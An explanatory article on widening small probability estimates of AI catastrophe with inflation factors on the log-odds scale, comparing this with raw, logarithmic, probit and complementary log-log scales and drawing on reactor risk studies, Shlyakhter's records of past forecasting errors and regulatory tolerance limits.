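# Widening small probability estimates of AI catastrophe on the log-odds scale

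## Stated ranges, log-odds and tolerance limits

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe, such as the death of most of humanity. Many of these estimates are small, for example one percent by the end of the century or one in a thousand per year. Careful estimators add a range to show their uncertainty. But in fields where experts' ranges could later be checked, the true value has often fallen outside them. Some risk analysts therefore widen an expert's range before they use it. They multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by an *inflation factor*, *k*, based on the record of past errors.

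A probability must lie between zero and one, so widening the range around a small estimate on the probability scale can push its lower end below zero. Widening the range on the log-odds scale avoids this, but does not guarantee that the result will still be useful to a regulator or company that wants to compare it with the highest risk it will accept.

### Odds and log-odds

The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 10 percent chance has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). They are zero for a 50 percent chance and negative for anything less likely.

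| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |

Below the 10 percent row, each probability is a tenth of the one above it, and the log-odds fall by 2.40, then 2.31, then 2.30. The drop approaches the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.303, because the odds, p/(1−p), almost equal p when p is small. The move from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is therefore about as long on the log-odds scale as the move from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, though it is ten times as long on the probability scale.

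The log-odds scale is also unbounded, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)) converts every point L on it back to a probability strictly between zero and one.

### Two readings of a range around a probability

A *stated range* is the pair of lower and upper bounds that an estimator gives. Unless the estimator specifies otherwise, the usual convention is a 90 percent range, with a 5 percent chance that the true value lies below the lower bound and a 5 percent chance that it lies above the upper one. It is much less clear what the "true value" would be when the quantity is itself a probability than when it is, for example, the height of a mountain.

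A range around a probability sometimes expresses uncertainty about a fact. *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (Stark, 2022) gives the example of a biased coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. A range around that chance expresses ignorance about the coin, and a few thousand tosses would narrow it. This ignorance is separate from the randomness of the next toss, which would remain even if the chance were known.

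A similar range can be put around the output of a model. The US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Probabilities for the San Francisco Bay Region 2002–2031* puts the chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in those thirty years at 0.62, with a range of 0.38 to 0.85. According to a footnote, 2.5 percent of the viable models in the calculation had probabilities below 0.38 and 2.5 percent had probabilities above 0.85. This makes it a 95 percent range, and strictly it describes how much the models' probabilities differ.

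The other reading requires no hidden fact. A person may look at thin evidence and decline to choose between 2 percent, 8 percent and everything in between. Philosophers represent this state of mind by a set of probabilities, which *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) compares to a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion. Someone who is undecided between two bets in this way may stay undecided even after one of them is improved by a penny, whereas someone indifferent between them would take the improved bet.

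The encyclopedia's main illustration is an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. It holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is likelier than blue, and the second that blue is likelier than red. No single set of exact probabilities fits both choices. A set that lets the chance of blue lie anywhere from zero to two thirds can accommodate them, given some dislike of unknown odds. (Some economists think the choosers simply suspect whoever is offering the bet.)

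The difference between the readings matters a good deal for widening. A median, an average and a 95th percentile are all properties of a distribution, and a committee has no distribution until someone decides how much weight each member gets. An estimator who meant "I will not choose between these numbers" has supplied only two endpoints. An analyst can still pick a center and stretch the endpoints around it, but any percentiles then attached to them are the analyst's addition.

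### Why a single event says little about the range

The San Francisco earthquake will either happen by the end of 2031 or not, and neither outcome would show the probability range from 0.38 to 0.85 to be wrong. Stark asks whether anyone could, even in principle, run the next fifty years repeatedly to see how often a large earthquake happens.

If a forecaster spreads her belief over several possible values of the probability, the chance she gives to the event is the average of those values, the *mean* of her distribution. Suppose one person is certain that the chance is 5 percent, and another splits her belief evenly between 1 percent and 9 percent. Both give the event a probability of 5 percent, so a single outcome counts equally for or against both of them and cannot show how wide the range should have been.

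A long run of uneventful years is only weak evidence for the lower end of a range. For a single year, USGS gives the same earthquake a probability of 0.04, with a range of 0.02 to 0.08. A quiet year has a 98 percent chance if the lower figure is right and a 92 percent chance if the upper one is, so it favors the lower figure by a factor of only 1.07. Ten quiet years in a row, treated as independent, would favor it by less than two to one. The problem also extends beyond rare events. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024), a machine-learning paper, cites proofs that nobody can learn a distribution over probabilities from ordinary outcome data without strong prior assumptions.

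There is also no simple way to reward forecasters for honest ranges. For a single probability, a strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster her best expected score only if she reports what she believes. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, proved that no such rule exists for forecasts given as sets of probabilities if the score depends only on the forecast and the outcome. Under that condition, a rule that never penalises honesty must give every forecast the same score. They avoid this problem by having the person who will use the forecast announce a lottery over methods of turning the set into a decision, then draw one after the forecaster has reported. This rewards a forecaster for saying how unsure she is, but it doesn't show whether she should have been less sure.

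Some statisticians conclude that giving a number at all is a mistake. *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009), a chapter in a collection edited by David Collier, Jasjeet Sekhon and Philip Stark, judges both the estimate and the margin to be shaky in an earlier USGS figure of 0.7 ± 0.1 for an earthquake before 2030. USGS later gave 0.62 and then, in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016), 0.72 for a later window. The figures are close, but they draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement does not test them the way repeated tosses test a probability stated for a coin.

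Stark calls the general practice "quantifauxcation", which means assigning a meaningless number and then assuming it must mean something because it is a number. If that fairly describes AI risk estimates, which have no equivalent of the fault maps and past earthquakes used in earthquake forecasts, then widening their ranges only produces more meaningless numbers. This objection is serious, and no choice of scale removes it. But Stark also lists overconfidence among the known failings of human judgment, which gives anyone who is going to use an expert's range anyway a reason to widen it first.

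### The widening rule

The rule needs a *central estimate*, which is the median of the distribution: the true value is as likely to lie above it as below. Writing L(p) for the log-odds of p, the analyst computes

L(new bound) = L(central estimate) + k × [L(old bound) − L(central estimate)]

once for each bound, and converts the results back to probabilities. With k = 1 nothing changes. With k = 2 each bound moves twice as far from the center, measured in log-odds. The central estimate stays where it was. An analyst who thinks that the central estimate is itself too high or too low can move it, but that is a different operation, *recalibration*, and it needs its own justification.

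The one-year earthquake figures are a convenient example. USGS reports means with 95 percent bounds, so treating 0.04 as a median is a simplification for the arithmetic. The value k = 2 is also arbitrary.

| | Lower bound | Central estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Log-odds | −3.892 | −3.178 | −2.442 |
| Distance from center | −0.714 | 0 | +0.736 |
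| Distance × 2 | −1.428 | 0 | +1.471 |
| New log-odds | −4.606 | −3.178 | −1.707 |
| New probability | 1.0% | 4% | 15.4% |

The range of 2 to 8 percent has become one of about 1 to 15 percent. The two bounds moved almost equally far in log-odds, but the lower bound fell by one percentage point while the upper bound rose by more than seven. The median has not changed, but the mean has risen because the high values now lie much further above the median than the low values lie below it. As a rough indication, the average of the two bounds rose from 5 percent to about 8 percent.

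Widening a range in log-odds keeps both bounds between 0 and 1. The thirty-year earthquake probability is estimated at 0.62, with a range of 0.38 to 0.85. Doubling the distance from 0.62 to each bound in log-odds gives a range of 0.19 to 0.95. Doubling it on the ordinary scale would raise the upper bound to 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1.

A second way to describe the width of a range is the *error factor*, f, the ratio of the upper bound to the central estimate. In the one-year example, f was 2 before widening and about 3.8 after, which is close to 2 squared. For small probabilities, k acts almost as an exponent on f, because the log-odds distance from the center to the upper bound is nearly ln f, and k times ln f is the logarithm of f to the power k. A modest k can therefore greatly widen a range that was already wide. For example, if a range runs from a tenth of the estimate to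 ten times the estimate, f is 10, and k = 2 raises it to nearly 100.

### Tolerance limits

A *tolerance limit* is the highest probability of a specified harm, over a specified period, that a regulator or developer will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews such limits across several industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, a common rule is that operators must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

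The aviation figure is so strict because it covers a single failure condition. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a broader target of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so an equal share of the target for each is one in a billion per hour. Koessler and colleagues describe the reverse for American rocket launches. Regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total permitted risk about the same.

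A limit is also incomplete without a time period. The chance of a large San Francisco earthquake is 4 percent over one year and 62 percent over thirty, so if a regulator set a limit of 10 percent without giving a period, the risk would be within the limit over one year and above it over thirty.

A tolerance limit is a choice about how much risk people should have to accept, and regulators have chosen very different limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable levels from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. According to OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, experts at the AI Action Summit acknowledged that such limits are full of value judgments, which a precise figure can hide.

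A risk with a central estimate of one in 100,000 per year and an error factor of 10 has an upper bound of one in 10,000, the limit above which British nuclear regulators call a risk unacceptable. Widening the range with k = 2 raises the upper bound to about one in 1,000, ten times the limit, while the central estimate stays at a tenth of it. Whether the risk passes then depends on which of those figures the regulator compares with the limit. Estimates of AI catastrophe often start with wider ranges than this one, and they have no track record of their own from which to take k. It is unclear whether any of them, once widened, can still fall clearly on one side of a limit.

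## Reactor parts and benzene in soil: two earlier rules for widening small risks

From the 1970s to the 1990s, analysts of reactor accidents and toxic chemicals had to widen estimates of small risks with little track record to go by, as people estimating AI risk do now. Their problem was milder because they calculated the risks from quantities that somebody could measure again, such as how often a valve sticks or how much of a substance a soil sample contains. Their work produced two rules for widening ranges, both on a logarithmic scale, which is almost the same as the log-odds scale for small probabilities.

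### The reactor rule

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, estimated how often a nuclear plant would have a serious accident. There was far too little experience of such accidents to estimate their frequency directly, so the analysts calculated it from the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts. This approach is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

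The failure rates were uncertain too. Bohn, Wheeler and Parry (1988), in *Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describe how analysts in the 1975 study plotted valve failure rates from ten sources and fitted a *lognormal* distribution to them. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal curve. Multiplying the median by a single error factor gives the 95th percentile, and dividing the median by the same factor gives the 5th. Even these data involved judgment, because records of this kind usually count the failures but often leave out the exact hours of operation, which engineers then have to estimate.

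The Lewis Committee, which reviewed the study, called its error bounds "greatly understated". The Electric Power Research Institute replied in a report that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by that much. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal paper that compares the study's predictions with the record of operating reactors, describes this exchange.

Several reactor studies of the early 1980s widened the 1975 curves, partly to correct for experts' overconfidence. *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses* (Martz, 1984) describes the popular method, in which analysts kept the 1975 study's 5th and 95th percentile values but relabelled them as the 20th and 80th percentiles.

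The inflation factor follows from the normal curve, on which the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median and the 80th percentile 0.842. Suppose the stated upper bound is f times the median, which puts it a distance of ln f above the median on the logarithmic scale. If that bound is really only the 80th percentile, one standard deviation must be ln f / 0.842. The true 95th percentile then lies at

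1.645 × (ln f / 0.842) ≈ 1.95 × ln f

above the median, so k is about 1.95. Used as an exponent on f, this turns an error factor of 3 into about 8.6 and one of 10 into about 90.

Relabelling leaves the median unchanged but can greatly raise the mean, which for a lognormal distribution is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. With an error factor of 10, relabelling raises the mean from about 2.7 times the median to about 42 times. An analyst who carries means through the rest of the calculation therefore uses a failure rate for this part about sixteen times as high as before.

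Martz thought the popular procedure usually went too far. He proposed an empirical Bayes model, which estimates a distribution's spread from the data instead of fixing it in advance, and compared its results with the relabelled curves. In one case the relabelled curve was more than a hundred times broader than his model's. In another, he found that the most widening anyone could justify was to treat the 5th percentile as the 12th, and so the 95th as the 88th. The 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median and the 88th lies 1.175 above it, so k is 1.645/1.175, or 1.4. An error factor of 10 would then become 25 instead of 90.

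Apostolakis (1985) responded with a three-page note, *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis: How Good Are the Experts?* Martz's reply, *Response to “The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis”* (1985), appeared in the same issue. A year later Roger Cooke published a comment, *Problems with Empirical Bayes*, and Martz replied to that too. So even for valves and pumps, the size of the correction was still in dispute ten years after the original study.

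Jane Booker and Mary Meyer of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who wrote an appendix on expert opinion for Bohn and colleagues, would have widened the range much more. They warned that the 5th and 95th percentiles experts give are more likely to be about the 33rd and 67th, which would make k about 3.7. They suggested doubling or tripling the range as one remedy, but added that there was "no clear answer" to how much adjustment it needs. Even tripling the range on a logarithmic scale would widen it less than their own percentiles imply.

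| What the stated 5th and 95th percentiles really are | k | Error factor 3 becomes | Error factor 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th and 95th | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 12th and 88th | 1.4 | 4.7 | 25 |
| 20th and 80th | 1.95 | 8.6 | 90 |
| 33rd and 67th | 3.7 | 61 | about 5,500 |

Tests on questions with known answers give some support to a factor near 2. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, describe a test in which ten experts gave 5th and 95th percentiles for the reliability of eight space systems. The true value fell outside 35 of the 80 ranges, whereas well-calibrated 90 percent ranges would have missed about 8. If half the misses fell on each side, the experts' bounds were about the 22nd and 78th percentiles, and k would be 2.1. But in a test on how airborne particles settle, three of the four experts were well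 calibrated and needed no widening.

Winkler and colleagues also cite a comparison of engineers' judgments about reactor repair times with plant records. In eleven of twelve cases, the engineers' mean was within a factor of four of the recorded mean, but they consistently understated how much repair times varied between plants or components. Widening makes most sense when, as here, the central estimate is tolerable but the range is too narrow.

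### Shlyakhter's data on past errors

The reactor rule picked its new percentiles by convention. Alexander Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, wanted to derive the correction from the record of past errors. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, measured each error in units of the uncertainty that the original researchers had claimed:

x = (a − A) / Δ

Here A is the old estimate, Δ is its stated standard deviation, and a is the true value, for which he used a much more precise later measurement. For example, the recommended mass of the electron was 0.510976 ± 0.000007 MeV in 1961 and 0.510999 MeV by 1990. The 1961 value was therefore off by 3.3 of its stated standard deviations. If errors followed the normal curve, one that large would occur about once in a thousand measurements.

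He collected 79 such pairs for the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of atomic nuclei and 76 for neutron scattering lengths, which describe how strongly nuclei deflect neutrons. In these data, 15 to 30 percent of errors exceeded two standard deviations, compared with about 5 percent on a normal curve. About 5 percent exceeded four standard deviations, about 700 times the share a normal curve predicts.

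Soil measurements showed much the same pattern. Lawyers preparing for litigation had asked for repeat measurements of uranium in soil around a former uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, which gave Shlyakhter about 200 pairs of measurements from the same samples. His companion paper, *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, names one uncertainty the original measurements had missed: how much of the uranium the chemical treatment had extracted from the soil.

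Forecasts did much worse. Shlyakhter used United Nations population projections for 1985, made about twelve years earlier, and the US government's energy projections for 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Both sets gave a reference figure with a high and a low variant. The 1987 energy projections were somewhat more accurate than the 1983 ones, but their ranges were narrower, so their errors were about as large relative to those ranges. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found the same pattern in successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime. The errors shrank over the years, but so did the stated uncertainties, so x did not improve.

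### From past errors to an inflation factor

To turn this record into a correction, Shlyakhter supposed that the true standard deviation is t times the stated one, and that t varies from one estimate to the next. Because experts are mostly overconfident, he let t take only values above 1. A parameter u controls how far above 1 it tends to lie. For any given t, the error x follows a normal curve with standard deviation t. Averaging over all the possible values of t gives a curve with much longer tails than the normal one. With u = 0 the stated uncertainty is exactly right and the curve is normal. For u of at least 1 and errors of at least three stated standard deviations, the chance of an error larger than |x| is roughly

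S(x) ≈ exp(−|x| / (0.7u + 0.6)).

The physical and soil measurements fitted u of about 1, and the population and energy projections u of about 3.

A 95 percent range should leave out 5 percent of true values. Setting S(x) to 0.05 gives |x| = (0.7u + 0.6) × ln 20, and ln 20 is very nearly 3. With u = 1 the range has to reach 3.9 stated standard deviations on either side (3.8 without the approximation). A normal 95 percent range reaches 1.96, so k is about 2. With u = 3 it has to reach 8.1, and k is about 4. The same steps work for other ranges:

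| | k for a 90% range | k for a 95% range | k for a 99% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 (measurements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| u = 2 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| u = 3 (projections) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.8 |

The factor grows from left to right because the tails of the observed errors fall away more slowly than those of a normal curve. The reactor rule instead replaces one lognormal curve with a wider one, so the same k applies at every percentile. Shlyakhter reported that a normal curve with one enlarged standard deviation fitted the combined physical measurements very poorly. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an analyst who picks k to correct the 95th percentile and uses the same widened curve for the 99th will still get a 99th percentile bound that is too low.

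The value of 4 also depends on how Shlyakhter read the forecasts. The forecasters gave no probability that the truth would fall between their high and low variants, so he assumed they meant 68 percent, which makes half the distance between the variants one standard deviation. He acknowledged that a higher percentage would make the forecasters look worse. With u = 3, about 90 percent of true values lie within 6.2 of these half-distances, so if the forecasters had meant a 90 percent range, that range would have needed a k of about 6.

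Shlyakhter's exclusions also lower the factor. He dropped every country with an error of ten standard deviations or more, which left 114 of 164 in the article; 133 remain in his longer account. In the energy data he omitted about a quarter of the sectors in each year because their errors exceeded 100 standard deviations. Some of these errors may be that large only because the high and low variants almost coincided. But he described the excluded countries as cases in which the forecasters had, in effect, used the wrong model, for example by failing to foresee a large migration. His factors therefore correct for ordinary overconfidence among forecasters whose model was roughly right. Even the physical measurements were consistent with the exponential curve, in a formal test, only for errors below four standard deviations.

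### The benzene example

Shlyakhter applied the method to a very small risk, the chance that benzene in soil a child swallows will eventually give the child cancer. The model multiplies the concentration of benzene in the soil by the amount of soil swallowed per day, the number of days of exposure and the strength of benzene as a carcinogen. It then divides by body weight and lifespan. The concentration, the daily amount and the carcinogenic strength each have a lognormal distribution. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for every input, calculates the risk, and repeats this 1,000 times to produce a distribution of risks.

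Subtracting one tiny risk from another would say little here, so he defined the error on logarithms:

x = (ln a − ln A) / ln(GSD)

The geometric standard deviation, GSD, is the factor by which the risk changes when its logarithm moves by one standard deviation. An error of x = 2 therefore means that the risk is wrong by a factor of GSD². Expressing errors this way makes his measurements of overconfidence, which mostly come from quantities such as masses and populations, usable for small risks.

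His inputs imply a median lifetime risk of about 0.16 in a billion. If the stated distributions are right, the 95th percentile is about 1.4 in a billion. With u = 1, the 95th percentile rises to nearly 9 in a billion, about six times as high, and the median does not change. Shlyakhter noted that a cruder method, which sets every uncertain input to its pessimistic 5th or 95th percentile and multiplies them, gives a similar figure of 8.8 in a billion. He called the match a coincidence and warned that the cruder method might not be cautious enough in other cases.

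He also thought that u = 1 might be too low for this risk, because the estimate depends on a guess about how much soil children will swallow over ten years, and such guesses may be no better than energy forecasts. With u = 3, the upper bound is roughly 500 in a billion, about 60 times the bound for u = 1. The increase comes entirely from a different judgment about which past errors the present ones will resemble.

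### From valves and soil to AI catastrophe

The arithmetic carries over easily to AI estimates. For a central estimate of one in 100,000 with an error factor of 10, the reactor rule gives an upper bound of nine in 10,000 on either the logarithmic or the log-odds scale, and the two results differ by less than 0.1%. The choice of scale starts to matter when the widened bound is no longer small, because widening on a logarithmic scale can produce a probability above one.

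Because a purely logarithmic scale has no ceiling, Shlyakhter's long tails can also make the mean infinite, which is impossible for a probability. With u = 1, this happens whenever the original error factor is above about 5.2, and in the benzene example that factor was 8.6. On the log-odds scale, the mean can rise a great deal but always stays below one.

The starting point of these rules is harder to apply to AI. Both rules widen ranges that analysts had already built by a standard method, one from failure records and the other from measured inputs and a simulation. Shlyakhter wanted his factors applied openly and only after that step, so that a later reader could remove them. Many estimates of AI catastrophe lack such a step. A forecaster may widen her own range because she knows that people tend to be overconfident, and an analyst who then multiplies it by 2 corrects for the same fault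 twice. Martz's objection to the reactor studies applies more strongly here, since he at least had failure data to show that a default correction was too large.

A further difference is whether the quantity being estimated has a true value. More years of operation will reveal a valve's failure rate, but Winkler and colleagues argued that a serious accident at a particular nuclear plant in the coming year has no "true" probability, because its causes might include terrorists, a worker turning the wrong dial or an amateur pilot losing control. An AI catastrophe resembles the plant accident more than the valve. Errors in elicited probabilities are a closer comparison, but they come from questions that have since been settled.

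Shlyakhter acknowledged that the historical data available to an analyst are usually "only partially relevant", and that a record of past misunderstandings cannot prevent a new one in a significantly different situation. He still thought a rough correction was better than none, and in the companion paper he proposed the same approach for extreme global warming, another improbable event with very large consequences. That is reasonable for someone who has to use a range anyway. But it does little to help AI analysts choose between u = 1 and u = 3. The cases he excluded, in which the forecasters had the wrong model, may also be the ones that most resemble a failed forecast about AI.

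The worked cases below use k = 2, 3 and 4. The reactor rule and Shlyakhter's measurements both support a value near 2, at least in their own fields, and his population and energy projections support one near 4. A value of 3 corresponds to u = 2, which lies between the values from his two groups of data. Nobody has measured k for estimates of AI catastrophe, so all three values are illustrations.

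## A one percent estimate widened on three scales

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst puts the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 1 percent, with a range of 0.2 to 5 percent. The lower bound is a fifth of the central estimate and the upper bound is five times it, so the error factor is 5. The example uses inflation factors of 2, 3 and 4, as suggested by the reactor studies and Shlyakhter's record of past errors. The analyst must also choose a scale for measuring the distance from the center to each bound, and this choice can make the widened upper bound several times larger.

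### Raw probabilities and logarithms

On the ordinary probability scale, the lower bound is 0.8 percentage points below the center and the upper bound is 4 points above it. With k = 2 these distances become 1.6 and 8 points, so the range runs from −0.6 to 9 percent. With k = 3 it runs from −1.4 to 13 percent. In both cases the lower bound is negative, which is impossible for a probability.

Cutting the range off at zero would give 0 to 9 percent, but Shah (2026) argues in *Linear versus Log-Log Confidence Intervals for Kaplan-Meier Survival Estimates* that a truncated range looks more precise than the data justify. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they put a range around the chance that a patient survives to a given day. In a practice dataset that Shah uses, one of 84 patients in a treatment group died, and the estimated risk of death by day 61 is 1.76 percent, with a standard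 error of 1.74 points. The 95 percent range for that risk is −1.7 to 5.2 percent on the raw scale and 0.25 to 11.8 percent on a scale that cannot produce impossible values. Cutting the raw range off at zero would leave its upper bound at 5.2 percent, less than half of 11.8 percent.

Working with the logarithm of the probability keeps the lower bound above zero, because it replaces differences with ratios. The stated bounds are the central estimate divided by 5 and multiplied by 5. With k = 2 the factor is 5², or 25, and the range is 0.04 to 25 percent. With k = 3 the factor is 5³, or 125, and the range is 0.008 to 125 percent, which has an impossible upper bound.

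A logarithmic scale suits quantities that must be positive but have no upper limit. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, recommends it for widening a range around any positive quantity. The post's example is the total distance that the American football player Tom Brady threw the ball in his professional career. The blogger first guessed 20,000 to 100,000 yards, then divided the lower bound and multiplied the upper bound by 1.5, which gave about 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already inside the first range. The upper bound moved about seven times as far as the lower one, but a total of 150,000 yards is still possible, however unlikely. A probability cannot exceed 100 percent, and widening a range of probabilities on a logarithmic scale can push the upper bound past that limit.

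### The calculation in log-odds

On the log-odds scale, the calculation for k = 2 is as follows.

| | Lower bound | Central estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Log-odds | −6.2126 | −4.5951 | −2.9444 |
| Distance from center | −1.6175 | 0 | +1.6507 |
| Distance × 2 | −3.2350 | 0 | +3.3014 |
| New log-odds | −7.8301 | −4.5951 | −1.2938 |
| New odds | 0.000398 | 0.0101 | 0.274 |
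| New probability | 0.04% | 1% | 21.5% |

The last step divides the odds by one plus the odds, so the upper bound is 0.274/1.274, or 0.215.

Multiplying odds gives the widened upper bound without logarithms. A probability of 5 percent has odds of 1 to 19 and a probability of 1 percent has odds of 1 to 99, so the odds at the stated upper bound are 99/19, or about 5.21, times the odds at the central estimate. Widening with k = 2 multiplies the central odds by 5.21 twice, with k = 3 three times, and with k = 4 four times.

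| k | Raw probability | Logarithm of probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as stated) | 0.2% to 5% | 0.2% to 5% | 0.2% to 5% |
| 2 | −0.6% to 9% | 0.04% to 25% | 0.04% to 21.5% |
| 3 | −1.4% to 13% | 0.008% to 125% | 0.008% to 59% |
| 4 | −2.2% to 17% | 0.0016% to 625% | 0.0016% to 88% |

The central estimate is 1 percent throughout, though the mean rises as the range widens. The lower bounds in the last two columns agree because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are tiny. Only the log-odds column contains no impossible values, but its upper bounds are still surprisingly high. The original range left a 5 percent chance that the risk was above 5 percent, while widening it with k = 3 leaves a 5 percent chance that the risk is above 59 percent.

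### Why the upper bound rises so steeply

Each increase of 1 in k adds 1.65 to the log-odds of the upper bound, but the resulting increase in probability varies. From the center of 1 percent, the upper bound rises to 5, 21.5, 59 and then 88 percent, in steps of 4, 16.5, 37 and 29 percentage points.

For a small step in log-odds, the change in probability is approximately the step times p(1−p). The factor p(1−p) is about 0.01 when p is 1 percent and peaks at 0.25 when p is 50 percent. A step of 0.1 therefore adds about 0.1 percentage points near 1 percent, but about 2.5 points near 50 percent. Above 50 percent, the changes in probability shrink again, which is why the increase from k = 3 to k = 4 is smaller than the one before it.

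Increasing k from 1 to 4 lowers the lower bound by less than 0.2 percentage points and raises the upper bound by 83 percentage points.

Raising k from 2 to 3 moves the upper bound from about one in five to more than one in two. The choice of k therefore matters much more than it appears to, and no record of past AI estimates can settle it.

### The case for log-odds

The most obvious advantage of the log-odds scale is that it keeps both bounds between 0 and 1. It also treats an event and its absence alike. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe, with a range of 0.2 to 5 percent, is the same estimate as a 99 percent chance of avoiding it, with a range of 95 to 99.8 percent, so widening either one should give the same result.

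On the logarithmic scale, the result depends on whether the analyst widens the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it. Widening the chance of avoiding it with k = 3 gives a range of 87.5 to 101.4 percent, which implies a chance of catastrophe between −1.4 and 12.5 percent. Widening the chance of catastrophe directly gave an upper bound of 125 percent, ten times as high. Survival analysis has a similar problem. In *Package 'km.ci'*, a statistical software manual, Strobl advises against both raw and logarithmic ranges for survival probabilities because both can run outside 0 to 1. On the log-odds scale, switching from an event to its absence only reverses the sign, so the upper bound for catastrophe is 59 percent either way.

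*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) provides a precedent for correcting experts' probabilities in log-odds. It uses a calibration coefficient, κ, which it traces to Lindley (1982). If an expert is overconfident, κ is below 1 and the model pulls the expert's log-odds toward a baseline. An unbiased expert's 1 percent would become about 6 percent with an arbitrary κ of 0.5 and a baseline of 30 percent, which the paper uses in an illustration.

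That operation is recalibration rather than widening. The paper uses "overconfident" for forecasts that are too close to 0 or 1, whereas widening addresses ranges that are too narrow. An expert can have either fault without the other. The precedent therefore shows that log-odds are a workable scale for adjusting probabilities, but it gives no evidence about how far to widen a range.

### The case against log-odds

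A bound between 0 and 1 can still be badly wrong. On the log-odds scale, even an absurd inflation factor of 10 gives a permissible upper bound, 99.9993 percent. An analyst who gets 125 percent on the logarithmic scale knows that something has gone wrong, but may not question a result of 59 percent on the log-odds scale.

Using one k for both bounds also assumes that the estimator was equally overconfident in both directions on the log-odds scale. Shlyakhter found that even his physical measurements had asymmetric errors, and that treating positive and negative errors separately gave a better fit. An estimate of catastrophe might be too low because its author overlooked a way for things to go wrong, or too high because a vivid scenario had too much influence. Nobody has a record of such errors that would show which is more common. An analyst who thought only the upper side was too narrow could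 apply k = 3 there and leave the lower bound alone, which would give 0.2 to 59 percent.

The inflation factors come from scales other than log-odds. Shlyakhter measured errors in the original units, such as numbers of people, and for benzene he explicitly assumed that the same overconfidence would apply to lognormal variables. The reactor analysts worked with logarithms, but mostly for failure rates so small that logarithms and log-odds hardly differ. Neither Shlyakhter nor the analysts tested widening that moves a bound from 5 percent into the middle of the probability scale.

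Other scales also keep probabilities within bounds but give different answers. The statistics program SAS offers five scales for survival probabilities: linear, logarithmic, log-odds, log-log and arcsine-square root. Another common choice is the *probit* scale. Toxicologists first used it to relate the dose of a poison to the share of animals it kills. The probit of a probability p is the point that has a share p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left.

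The calculation for the upper bound with k = 3 has the same steps as before:

- The probit of 1 percent is −2.326 and that of 5 percent is −1.645, a distance of 0.6815.
- Three times that distance is 2.0445.
- Adding it to −2.326 gives −0.282, which converts back to 38.9 percent.

So the upper bound is 39 percent instead of 59. With k = 2 it is 17 percent instead of 21.5, and with k = 4 it is 66 percent instead of 88. The probit bounds are lower because the distance from 5 to 50 percent is 2.4 times the distance from 1 to 5 percent in probits, but only 1.8 times in log-odds. The probit scale also keeps estimates between 0 and 100 percent and treats an event and its absence alike, so neither property is a reason to prefer log-odds to probits.

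The *complementary log-log* scale, ln(−ln(1−p)), gives a higher bound. This is the scale Shah recommends, applied to the risk of death instead of the chance of survival. If catastrophes arrived at random at a constant average rate, −ln(1−p) would be the expected number over the period. Widening on this scale therefore multiplies that rate, which suits someone who thinks of catastrophe as a hazard that could strike at any time. The expected number is 0.01005 for a probability of 1 percent and 0.0513 for 5 percent, a ratio of 5.10. With k = 3, the new expected number is 0.01005 × 5.10³, or about 1.34, which corresponds to an upper bound of 74 percent. The scale treats an event and its absence differently, so if the analyst applies the same formula to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is 28 percent.

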